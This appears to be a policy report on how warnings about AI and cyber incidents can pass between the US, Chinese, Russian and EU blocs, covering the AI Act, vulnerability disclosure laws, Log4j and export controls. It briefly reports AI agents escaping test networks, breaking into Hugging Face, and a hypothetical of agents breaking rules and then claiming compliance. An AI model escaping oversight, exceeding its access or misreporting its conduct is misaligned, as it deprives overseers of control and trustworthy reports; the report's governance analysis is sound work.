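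Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to request documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were Chinese.

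### What may the AI Office pass on?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which OpenAI did, but may not require reports of future incidents. The Commission also received a report about the OpenAI agents that were active on a German software wiki from 11 May to 2 July and filled it with posts. It confirmed this on 7 September, three days after outside researchers published their findings, but a spokesman would not say when the report had arrived (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). The office may have known for weeks, or it may have learned about the case from the news.

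By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Because it still had to ask how many incidents there were, the Commission was not yet in a good position to warn others.

Article 78 of the act governs what the office may do with the reports. It requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Two of its paragraphs leave some room for warnings:

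- Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and spread warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. It creates no new power, and "cross-border" may mean only between EU members.
- Paragraph 5 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement covering AI incident reports appears to exist with Washington or Beijing.

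The office could therefore probably tell China that agents have been escaping from test networks through a certain kind of software, and recommend blocking outgoing traffic, but it could not include OpenAI's network diagrams.

The office may be able to reach Chinese developers more easily by writing to them directly than by going through their government. Each formal request for information has to state its purpose and what the office wants to know. If the office asked every provider of a model with systemic risk whether its test networks were open to a particular kind of escape, the question would alert them to the danger. Chinese recipients would get the same letter on the same day as American ones, and it would not need to mention where the problem had first appeared. The office has not said it intends to use requests this way.

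There is no public case of the AI Office passing a developer's incident report to a government outside the EU. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that Europe will work on early warnings with countries including Canada, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Warning China would be harder politically. American developers have a tense relationship with the Commission, and if they learned that it was sending reports of their failures to Beijing, they would have a strong reason to report as little as the law allowed. Washington might also object, even if the warnings contained no trade secrets.

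At least one person has ties to both blocs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. He also led the World Internet Conference's report on AI safety with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to that report. But Article 78 also covers panel members, so he could not simply tell his Chinese colleagues about a confidential report he had seen in Brussels.

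### Do other international bodies handle live incidents?

Most of the other candidates review evidence after it has become public.

| Body | Who belongs | Live incidents? | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Founding members include the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore; not China or Russia | No | Joint tests of models and work on testing methods |
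| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, including the United States and China | No | Full reports in 2025 and 2026, with shorter updates between them |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Americans and Chinese | No | A list of shared research priorities in 2025 |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Run by the OECD, which includes neither China nor Russia | Only those already public | Collects and sorts reports of incidents and hazards |
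| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | No | Set up to assess published evidence every year |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | No | Set up as a yearly meeting of governments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, Russia and at least 32 other countries; not the United States | No known role | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 |

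The safety institutes come closest to handling live information, because their staff test models and sometimes see dangerous behaviour before anyone else. The British institute's nineteen cases of unsanctioned action came from such tests. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works mainly on testing methods.

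In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign institutes, partly to represent the country in exchanges with them. A British or Singaporean tester who wanted to warn Chinese colleagues could therefore write to the association. However, Chinese companies do not report their incidents to it, so it may have few to share in return.

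Chinese and American scientists worked on both the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Singapore Consensus. Like Track II meetings, these documents give rivals a common account of the dangers and the research still to be done. A report that takes months to write is too slow to warn anyone about an escaped agent, but it can help officials learn from a failure even if they missed the original news.

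The OECD's monitor works much faster, and anyone in Beijing can read it. Schwab and colleagues note a sharp rise in its reports since January 2025. The separate AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. As the number grows, a good index becomes more useful to a safety team that cannot read every country's press.

### Two rival plans for a world body

Politics limits what the United Nations can do. The United States voted against appointing the scientific panel in February 2026. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, proposed that UN members explore a new institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme"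 to control AI. Even if governments created this institution, it would convene states over new capabilities, so an agent that escaped using already known abilities might not prompt a meeting.

Canada has also proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The model is promising because the United States, China and Russia all belong to that board. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed the idea mainly with allies. When reporters asked on 3 December whether the new board would definitely go ahead, he did not answer directly, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

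China's project is further along. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

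According to RCC, a body of communications authorities from mostly former Soviet states, the organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Safe AI is among its aims, but published accounts mention no system for reporting incidents. If the organisation built one, Chinese developers could use it to warn the many countries that run their models.

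Warnings shared through the Shanghai organisation might reach the other bloc. Its founding members include Indonesia and, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), Brazil. Both countries are also candidates to join the OECD. A Brazilian official who learned of a fault in a Chinese model through the organisation could tell European or American colleagues, if the organisation's rules allowed it.

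### Sharing inside the American bloc

American companies have a faster arrangement among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. The agreement lets one company's security team warn another's without negotiating a contract first.

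The agreement covers the kind of information a Chinese developer would want, but no Chinese company belongs to the forum. The public also doesn't know how well the agreement works. For example, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages across separate tests in May 2026, but no published account covers whether the other members heard about it before the Hugging Face break-in.

In the forum's best-known exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been pooling information about attempts, mostly by Chinese developers, to copy their models by distillation, according to press reports in April 2026. Competitors will evidently share sensitive findings when they face a common threat. But it is hard to imagine the forum admitting those Chinese developers, or the developers trusting its warnings.

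### Russia

Russia has fewer ways than China to exchange warnings with the American bloc. It belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of safety institutes. No Russian developer is known to offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, so the AI Office is unlikely to receive a report from one. Washington has no known AI dialogue with Moscow. Russia does belong to the Shanghai organisation. Its companies can also download the same Chinese and American open models as everyone else, along with any hidden faults in them.

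Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but none of the published summaries mentions AI. The declaration reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date. It also dealt with fuel supplies, UN reform and the limits of international courts, according to Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, but that remark did not include Putin.

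The meeting may still help indirectly. Xi called for open lines of communication and early consultation among the three powers to reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. Officials could bring AI into the nuclear dialogue by asking what each side would do if an AI system disrupted its early-warning network. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents that one side might mistake for an attack. An American AI agent loose in a Russian network would be a good reason to use the link, though it's unclear whether either government still would.

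### Who could relay a warning within days?

The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that could plausibly carry warnings between blocs, and mainly for failures at American companies. Suppose an American developer discovers on a Monday that someone has stolen a model's weights. Under the Code of Practice, it has until Saturday to tell the office. If the office needed two more days to check the report and remove trade secrets, a warning could reach Beijing a week after the discovery. That is far too late to stop an agent that is moving between networks, but early enough for developers to look for a similar weakness in their own defences.

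Warnings from China would be much slower to start. China's cyberspace authorities may learn of a serious breach quickly, but they have no obligation to tell the EU. The developer would have to report the incident, and only if it involved a model with systemic risk that the developer offered in the EU.

A friendly government could pass on a warning faster, but one side would first have to share it. Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes, has good relations with both the United States and China, and brought their scientists together for the Singapore Consensus. It could deliver a message within hours, which would be most useful when the two governments were not answering each other's calls.

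The UN Security Council can also meet at short notice, and all three powers have permanent seats. But its members tend to use meetings to assign blame, and it has no engineers to explain a technical fault.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions. That favours giving the AI Office contacts in Beijing and Washington over waiting for a world body. The EU and China already hold a high-level dialogue on digital policy, where officials could agree on whom to call and what the office may share.

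## Why does cyber incident information rarely cross US–China lines?

The United States and China have been trying to warn each other about cyberattacks for much longer than about AI. Their response teams exchanged reports more than a decade ago, and a hotline opened in 2016. The two countries appear to share little through those channels now. Many AI incidents are also cyber incidents, since an agent that escapes from a test often does so through a software flaw.

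### Why a warning can become a weapon

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. Until the software's maker releases a patch, a fix that users install, anyone who knows about the flaw can either guard against it or exploit it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the maker has had no time to fix.

Suppose an American company discovers that a certain message lets its sender take control of a popular type of mail server. If the company describes the message to a Chinese hospital, the hospital can block it. But Chinese intelligence could use the same description to break into any unpatched server of that type in the United States. The company can't tell the hospital what to block without also revealing how to carry out the attack.

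Sharing a flaw is less dangerous once a patch is out. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that about nine days passed between the report of a flaw and its patch in 2018–2019. A sender who waits that long gives away much less. But if attackers are already using the flaw, the receiver most needs the warning during those nine days.

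Reports of break-ins carry another risk, because they show what the victim can detect. Suppose an American bank reports that intruders entered on 3 March and that it noticed them on 9 May, when they copied a very large file. The report reveals that the bank missed two months of quieter activity. If the intruders work for the government that receives the report, they will copy smaller files next time.

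### One flaw under two sets of rules

American practice in disclosing security flaws is based mostly on custom. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time to fix it and then publishes. One of nearly 300 approved organisations gives the flaw a number in a shared catalogue, which feeds a public database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

China replaced much of this custom with law on 1 September 2021. The table compares the two systems, based on the summary of the Chinese rules in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) and Cary and Del Rosso's account of American practice.

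| Stage | American practice | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| An outside researcher finds a flaw | May tell the maker, sell the details, publish them or keep quiet | The rules encourage telling the maker and the authorities, and ban illegal sale or publication |
| The maker learns of it | No general duty to tell the government | Must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days |
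| Before the patch | Researchers usually wait, but may publish | No publication unless the maker and the authorities agree to it |
| Telling foreigners | No special rule for vulnerabilities | Unpublished details may go only to the product's maker |
| After the patch | Details enter a public database | Researchers may publish details together with the remedy, but not attack tools |

Suppose a researcher in Hangzhou finds a flaw in an American company's factory-control software on a Monday. She is allowed to email the company, which then has until Wednesday to tell China's industry ministry because it sells the software in China. If the patch takes nine days, the ministry knows about the flaw for a week while American factories can do little about it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might not know about it at all. The researcher is not allowed to tell CISA, or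 to warn a second American company whose software contains the same code.

Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, viewed the rules more favorably, arguing that they block the trade in cyber weapons but still let researchers tell a foreign maker about flaws in its product. That is correct, and telling the maker is the most important way to get a flaw repaired. But users often need a warning before the patch is finished, and the rules block such warnings.

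Other security experts worried more about the two-day deadline. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying researchers for reporting flaws, said the biggest problem would come if other countries copied it. Each government would then hold a store of unpatched flaws that foreign spies could steal. The EU has since adopted a narrower duty in its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

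### The case of Log4j

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In late 2021 a Chinese engineer found that an attacker could take over many of these products by getting Log4j to record a line of text containing a certain instruction. The instruction made Log4j fetch and run code from the attacker's server. American analysts rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

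The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of officials and company experts, reconstructed what happened in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). On 24 November the engineer, who worked for Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j, with a description of the flaw, the location of the faulty code and a working demonstration. Volunteers began to repair the code in public view, because so many products used Log4j that secrecy was impractical. On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese app WeChat, and Apache released a patch the next day, earlier than planned.

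The warning had therefore crossed from one bloc to the other 15 days before the flaw became widely known. It contained everything the volunteers needed, and no government had to approve it. Even so, the response took a great deal of work, with one American cabinet department spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

Later that month, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information. According to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* (2021), the company had missed the two-day deadline. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, quoted an analyst who said Alibaba should have told the authorities first so they could take defensive measures.

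It's doubtful that the deadline applied. South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* pointed out that the rules require companies to report flaws in their own products and only "encourage" them to report flaws in other people's. Alibaba owns the newspaper, but Duan and Xie's summary, written before the case, supports this reading. The ministry published no explanation. After the penalty, cautious companies had good reason to read the duty broadly. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes it as covering companies that operate networks as well as those that make products.

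Alibaba Cloud did not contest the suspension. It said it had not recognised at first how severe the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance. The penalty was mild and was not for contacting Apache. But an engineer who finds a similar flaw now has to think about the ministry as well as the software's maker. The Cyber Safety Review Board feared that this would deter researchers from reporting flaws abroad.

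The board also searched classified intelligence and company data for signs that a government had used the early information to attack. It found no confirmed use by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean attackers before 9 December. The only earlier activity, on 1 and 2 December, looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration. This counts against the idea that Chinese intelligence exploits every flaw found in China. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the 2021 rules, because the ministry told the board that Alibaba had not notified it until 13 December, when the flaw was already public.

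### Do reported flaws reach China's security services?

The first detailed evidence predates the rules and concerns a separate vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a 2017 study by the American security company Recorded Future, compared this database with its American counterpart. The Chinese database was usually faster, listing flaws an average of 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for the American one.

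Recorded Future then looked for exceptions among 17,940 flaws and found 268 that the American database had listed within six days and the Chinese one only after more than 28. Of these, 43% were high-severity, compared with about a third of all flaws. One flaw in Microsoft Office took 57 days to appear in the Chinese database, during which a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably holding back listings while it considered whether the flaws were useful for spying.

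Another of the study's arguments is weaker. Recorded Future saw a sign of interference in the fact that the American database was first to list 31 of 32 flaws (97%) that Chinese hacking groups had exploited. But it was also first to list 11 of 13 flaws (85%) used by a group linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and with so few cases, chance could easily account for the difference. The American database may simply be quick to list the kind of flaw that spies use.

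In early 2018 Recorded Future checked the 268 slow listings again and found that somebody had backdated 267 of them, by an average of 57 days. The dates it checked for ordinary listings had not changed. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* calls this a tacit confession. The agency might have changed the dates only because a report about its slowness had embarrassed it, but the change shows that it was willing to falsify a record that defenders relied on.

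The two studies show interference in what Chinese defenders were told. Because all these flaws were already public in the United States, the studies do not show that the ministry attacked foreigners with flaws companies had reported in confidence.

Cary and Del Rosso traced where confidential reports go under the 2021 rules. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national team for responding to cyber incidents. CNCERT shares information from its own database with technical partners, including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, a company that has worked for the Chinese military, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence. Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would be requiring companies to report every flaw to CISA and then inviting the CIA and the NSA to become partners in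 its database.

The Ministry of State Security also gets software flaws more directly, from companies that support its database. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of these companies and calculated from the membership requirements that they must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The actual submissions are secret. Hacking contests may be another source. Leaked messages from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a domestic competition, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

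Evidence that attackers have used these reports is weaker. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and said the new rules were a likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The hackers might also have become better at finding or buying flaws. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, nevertheless states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits submitted flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that China "could" use the rules in this way fits the public evidence better.

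The rules may help defenders too. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can program their products to recognise an attack before the patch arrives. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access, but they think it would give China a significant defensive advantage over the American system.

Foreign companies have seen less of the benefit. CNCERT published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws to the industry ministry but getting no reports about its products in return, and that reports from Chinese researchers had fallen sharply. This is a single anonymous case, but it is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

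### The flaws that Washington keeps

The US government also withholds vulnerabilities. Its agencies find or buy flaws, then decide whether to disclose them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

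The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations against the harm it could do if somebody else found it. If the board votes to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. The board reviews decisions to withhold each year. Flaws that came from a partner under a confidentiality agreement can be exempt from the process.

In 2023 the US government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors through this process, including ten it had withheld in earlier years, according to a report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The number still withheld is secret. The best-known withheld flaw was in Windows. The NSA used it for years before losing control of its attack tool, which criminals and states then copied, including for the WannaCry attack of 2017.

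The main difference from the Chinese system is that American companies don't have to submit the flaws they find in their own products to this process, so a foreign company that reports a flaw to an American one is not automatically reporting it to the NSA. But Chinese users have no reason to expect much protection from the board, because its published criteria are about how much the American government, businesses and consumers depend on a product. A flaw in a router sold mainly in China would do little damage in the United States and could be very useful for spying.

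*Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that recommends Washington strengthen its acquisition of zero-day flaws to stay competitive with China. If both governments are collecting these flaws, each will suspect that the other warns it only about those it can spare.

### What became of the channels

Before relations worsened, technical staff exchanged reports. Huang Chengqing, then the director of CNCERT, told China Daily in June 2013 that his team had received 32 cases from its American counterpart in the first four months of that year. He said it had dealt promptly with most, except for a few that lacked sufficient proof. He also complained that Americans had publicly made hacking accusations without contacting his team first. The cases these teams exchange typically involve a server in one country that criminals are using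 to attack another, so the team asked to shut it down reveals almost nothing by doing so.

The most ambitious agreement followed on 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies, though this did not cover ordinary spying. They also agreed to respond in good time to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, hold regular ministerial talks and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

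Officials held three rounds of talks in the following 15 months, ran an exercise together and opened the hotline in 2016. The Trump administration folded the work into a new dialogue, which met only once, in October 2017. Both sides said they would keep using the hotline. In late 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the promise on commercial theft, and prosecutors charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security. There is no public record of the hotline ever carrying an urgent warning.

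Whether the 2015 agreement reduced hacking is also disputed. The security company FireEye found a large decline in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the decline began in mid-2014, a year before the presidents met. Xi was reorganising the military and fighting corruption at the time, which may explain part of the decline. The agreement probably helped, but its channel for warnings was active for little more than two years.

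Companies had their own channel in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams that exchange details of attacks and get to know whom to call. In September 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese telecoms company Huawei because the US government had put it on a trade blacklist that May. FIRST is legally based in the United States and feared that private exchanges with Huawei would break export rules. The suspension did not require evidence that Huawei had misused shared information. Huawei's equipment was running in networks around the world, including those of American allies, and the operators of those networks are also worse off when Huawei's engineers learn of an attack late.

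The blacklist also affected warnings in the other direction. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer vulnerabilities to foreign makers after being blacklisted. This decline began before the 2021 rules, so Beijing is not responsible for all of the lost reports.

Microsoft kept its channel open for longer. Since 2008 it has given selected security companies details of flaws shortly before releasing the patches, so that they can prepare their products. It expelled one Chinese member in 2012 for leaking. In July 2025 attackers began breaking into servers running Microsoft's SharePoint software a day before the first patch came out, and eventually reached more than 400 organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and examined whether a programme member had leaked the details,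 but it has published no proof that one did.

The following month Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had cut back what it shares with members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. These members no longer get code demonstrating the flaw. They get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft thus based its decision on these countries' laws rather than on any particular company's conduct. The change leaves the companies' Chinese customers with less protection in the first hours after a patch, when attackers compare the old and new versions to find out what Microsoft has fixed.

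### When a warning sounds like a confession

American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden inside the networks of power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Later that year it emerged that another group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. China denies responsibility for both. Its national computer virus centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that Washington had invented the connection to Beijing.

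China also accuses the United States of hacking. In 2022 it said that the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees wanted for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. Six months later the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. American officials have not confirmed any of these accusations.

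Even an honest warning can make the recipient wonder how the sender knew. Suppose a Chinese agency learns that malicious code has reached an American water company and could stop its pumps. If the code belongs to the Chinese military and spread by accident, a warning would reveal an operation that Beijing has always denied. If it belongs to a criminal, the agency may have found it while spying on the water company, and a warning could reveal that spying. If the agency learned of the code from a security researcher in Shenzhen, the Americans may not believe that explanation.

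Officials can readily take indirect remarks about a cyber intrusion as an admission. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, had linked intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans took them as a threat and as an acknowledgement of the hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon. China has never confirmed this account. Officials who expect to be understood this way will probably say nothing about an intrusion, even one their government did not order.

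AI agents make the problem harder because a government can now claim that an agent broke into a foreign network by itself. The claim could be true, as it would be of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, or it could be a false excuse for an operation that went wrong. The other government would need the agent's instructions and logs to tell the difference, and a company would be very reluctant to hand those to a rival's security services.

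### What happens when AI finds flaws in bulk?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had similar models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

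By 22 May, after about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is roughly five times the minimum number of flaws, of any severity, that the Ministry of State Security's 151 supporting companies must together submit in a year. The programme then added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported.

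None of the launch partners is Chinese, and no later partner is publicly known to be. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services since September 2025, so a Chinese maker of office software or industrial controllers could not use Mythos Preview to check its own code, while its American competitors could.

Chinese organizations can benefit from the model without having access to it. Anthropic also scanned thousands of open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. Some of these have Chinese maintainers, who look after the code and approve changes. They may have received private reports about flaws in their projects, as Apache did from Alibaba, but there appears to be no public account of whether any did. Chinese companies can also install patches for Linux and other open-source software as soon as they come out, but they learn about the flaws at the same time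 as attackers, whereas a Glasswing partner may have had weeks to prepare.

China's reporting rules would complicate any attempt to include Chinese makers. If Anthropic told one about a flaw in its product, the maker would have two days to report it to the industry ministry. That matters little if only Chinese customers use the product. But if the flaw is in a component that American products share, the ministry and CNCERT's partners could learn of it before those products are safe. Anthropic says verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, so some will stay unpatched for much more than nine days.

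Anthropic or the maintainers could limit the damage by following Microsoft's new practice. When a patch comes out, they could send Chinese makers a general description of the flaw, the versions affected and a temporary protection. The makers would still be behind the Glasswing partners, but they would not have to work out for themselves which of several thousand patches to install first.

Chinese developers may soon have thousands of flaws in American software to report. Under the 2021 rules, they could tell each maker about its own product, as the Alibaba engineer told Apache, but they could not give CISA or the Glasswing partners a list. After the Log4j penalty, they would also be unwise not to tell the industry ministry. An American company that received such a report would have to assume that Chinese intelligence might already have it, and start work on the patch that day.

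## What do secrecy and export rules forbid?

American law lets a developer warn a Chinese company about most AI failures if the warning is general or public. The warning's legality becomes less certain as the developer adds the details a foreign engineer would need.

Suppose an American developer finds that a new training method makes its agents deceive their overseers by breaking rules and then reporting that they followed them. The developer believes a Chinese company is about to adopt the same method. The developer could publish a paper, send the company a general private warning, or send it the test results, the test code or the weights of the deceptive model. The table covers cases where the recipient is a private company and none of the material is classified.

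| Message | Does US export law forbid it? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Public paper | No, even if blacklisted companies read it | Clear |
| General private warning | No for most companies; a blacklisted one might need a licence | Fairly clear |
| Test results | Probably not for most companies | Less clear if they show how to defeat security software |
| Test code | Probably not for most companies | Unclear if the code resembles a hacking tool |
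| Model weights | No specific entry on the control list since November 2026, but the government can demand a licence by letter | Very unclear |

### When does a warning become an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export rules. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product or program. A note saying only that a certain method teaches AI agents to lie probably isn't technology, because it wouldn't help anyone build anything, but it might be if it explained the method in enough detail to copy.

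Even then, the sender might not need a licence. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, such as advanced chips and some hacking tools, and most technology not on the list can go to most Chinese companies without a licence. The list appears to have no entry for methods of training language models.

The recipient's identity can matter more than the content. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk, and sending them even unlisted technology usually requires a licence. It added Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, in January 2025. The American developer could therefore commit an offence by sending Zhipu, without a licence, the same detailed note that it could freely send to another Beijing company.

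A company can also break the rules without sending anything abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. If its findings included controlled technology, the developer might need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer in its San Francisco office read them, even if she was the best person to explain them to colleagues in Beijing.

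### Why a public paper is safer than a private letter

The export rules don't cover unclassified technology and software once the public can obtain them without restrictions on passing them on, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. There are narrow exceptions, including for some encryption software. If an American developer posts a paper online, the export rules don't stop a blacklisted Chinese company from reading it.

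The exemption also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, if the sender intends to publish it. A Chinese scientist could legally see the finding weeks before the public does. But the developer couldn't use this provision for a confidential letter it never meant to publish.

The developer's right to share the warning is clearest if it tells everybody, including people who might use the method to make deceptive agents on purpose. If it tries to limit that danger by telling only the Chinese company that needs to know, it has to work out whether its letter contains "technology" under the export rules and whether the company is on a list of restricted parties.

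BIS regulations have a separate exemption for standards work, in a section titled "Patents and standards-related activity". American engineers can share less sensitive technology, even with listed companies, while developing a technical standard that they intend to publish. Developers from both countries could use this exemption to write a common test for deceptive agents, but it wouldn't cover a private message about one company's failed training run.

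### Do the rules for software flaws cover deceptive agents?

One export control already makes an exception for warnings about software flaws and cyber incidents. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades a computer's monitoring or defences to take data or change how programs run. Security researchers objected that the control could stop them from reporting flaws across borders. In 2017 the group excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and BIS later adopted the change.

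Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. The American developer could argue that its test results fit this definition, because the Chinese company is responsible for its own agents. But the provision was written with software bugs in mind. A tendency to lie that an agent learned in training is not obviously a vulnerability, and the Chinese company may not have built the faulty agent yet.

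The developer would need this argument only if its results counted as technology for intrusion software. A step-by-step account of how agents disabled security software and altered its records might count, but a table showing that agents lied in 60 of 1,000 tests almost certainly would not.

Test code is harder to classify because the exclusion covers technology, not software. If the code counts as a controlled hacking tool, the sender needs a separate licence exception, and the recipient's status matters again. Law360 (2022), a legal news service, explains that this exception can cover vulnerability disclosure to private recipients in a group of countries that includes China, but has no general provision for government recipients there. The developer might therefore be able to send the code to a private company in Hangzhou but need a licence to send it to a state-run laboratory in Shanghai.

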